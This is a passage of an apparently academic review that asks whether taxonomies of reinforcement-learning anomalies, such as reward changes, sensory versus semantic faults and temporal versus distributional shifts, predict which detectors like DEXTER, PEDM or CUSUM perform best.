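If a taxonomy's classes predict which detectors work, detectors should rank about the same within a class and differently across classes. Reward changes fit this pattern almost perfectly. When the policy is frozen and doesn't use rewards, detectors without access to rewards can't detect a change in the reward rule, however large. Only Haider and colleagues' 2021 scheme and Wibowo and colleagues' components clearly separate reward changes from other anomalies.

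The division between sensory and semantic anomalies is a much worse guide to which detector will work. Nasvytis and colleagues, who proposed it, built two versions of their test with correlated noise. The sensory version adds the noise to what the agent observes, while the semantic version adds the same kind of noise to the true state just before each transition, which changes the dynamics. DEXTER, the detector that reads a window of observations, won almost everywhere in the sensory version and had the best AUROC in 11 of 12 semantic settings. PEDM was little better than chance in both.

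Within the semantic class, DEXTER beat PEDM on correlated noise and on most minor changes to the dynamics, but PEDM beat DEXTER on most severe ones. The anomaly's size and pattern over time, rather than its class, therefore predicted which detector did better. The class did affect how hard anomalies were to detect. On Reacher, a simulated arm, DEXTER's average AUROC was 0.73 with noise in the observations and 0.60 with noise in the state.

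Mittag and colleagues' families in OOD-RL-Bench come closer, because "temporal" and "distributional" describe the pattern of a fault instead of its location. Random noise and a delay both affect the lander's observations, but the noise was easy to detect and the delay was hard, so a scheme that separates them is useful. However, the families overlap, since sensor drift is an observation fault by location and a temporal one by pattern. The patterns also did not lead to reliable predictions. Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to do best on gradual changes, but it did not.

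Although Balloch's shortcuts and barriers describe how a change affects the solution, they also help to predict how soon the agent will meet the change, if it ever does. Agents that had learned to avoid lava were slow to discover that it had become safe, and DreamerV2 never did. When safe lava became deadly, the agents reacted much sooner. Most other schemes would put both changes in the same class, because the same object changed the same components, though in opposite directions.

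A scheme made for another purpose shouldn't be expected to make predictions about detectors. Danesh and Fern needed a list of ways to disturb a simulator. Wibowo and colleagues say their aim is to specify shifts and limit claims about robustness, not to diagnose an unknown shift. A good scheme for that purpose shows what a test has left out. If a detector has passed tests on noise and altered gravity, a scheme with five named components makes it obvious that nobody has tried a new reward rule, a different starting point or a policy running at lower precision.

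The reply works better for some taxonomies than for others. In their poster, Haider and colleagues separate describing a disturbance from identifying it, but they also say that once a hazard has been traced to its elements, it "can be detected and handled more easily". Experiments can test that claim about detection. It holds for rewards, but for driving on oil it depends on how far the vehicle slides. Nasvytis and colleagues define sensory and semantic anomaly detection as two tasks. Their results suggest choosing a detector by the size and timing of the expected fault, although an engineer might reasonably infer from the definitions that each task needs its own kind of detector.
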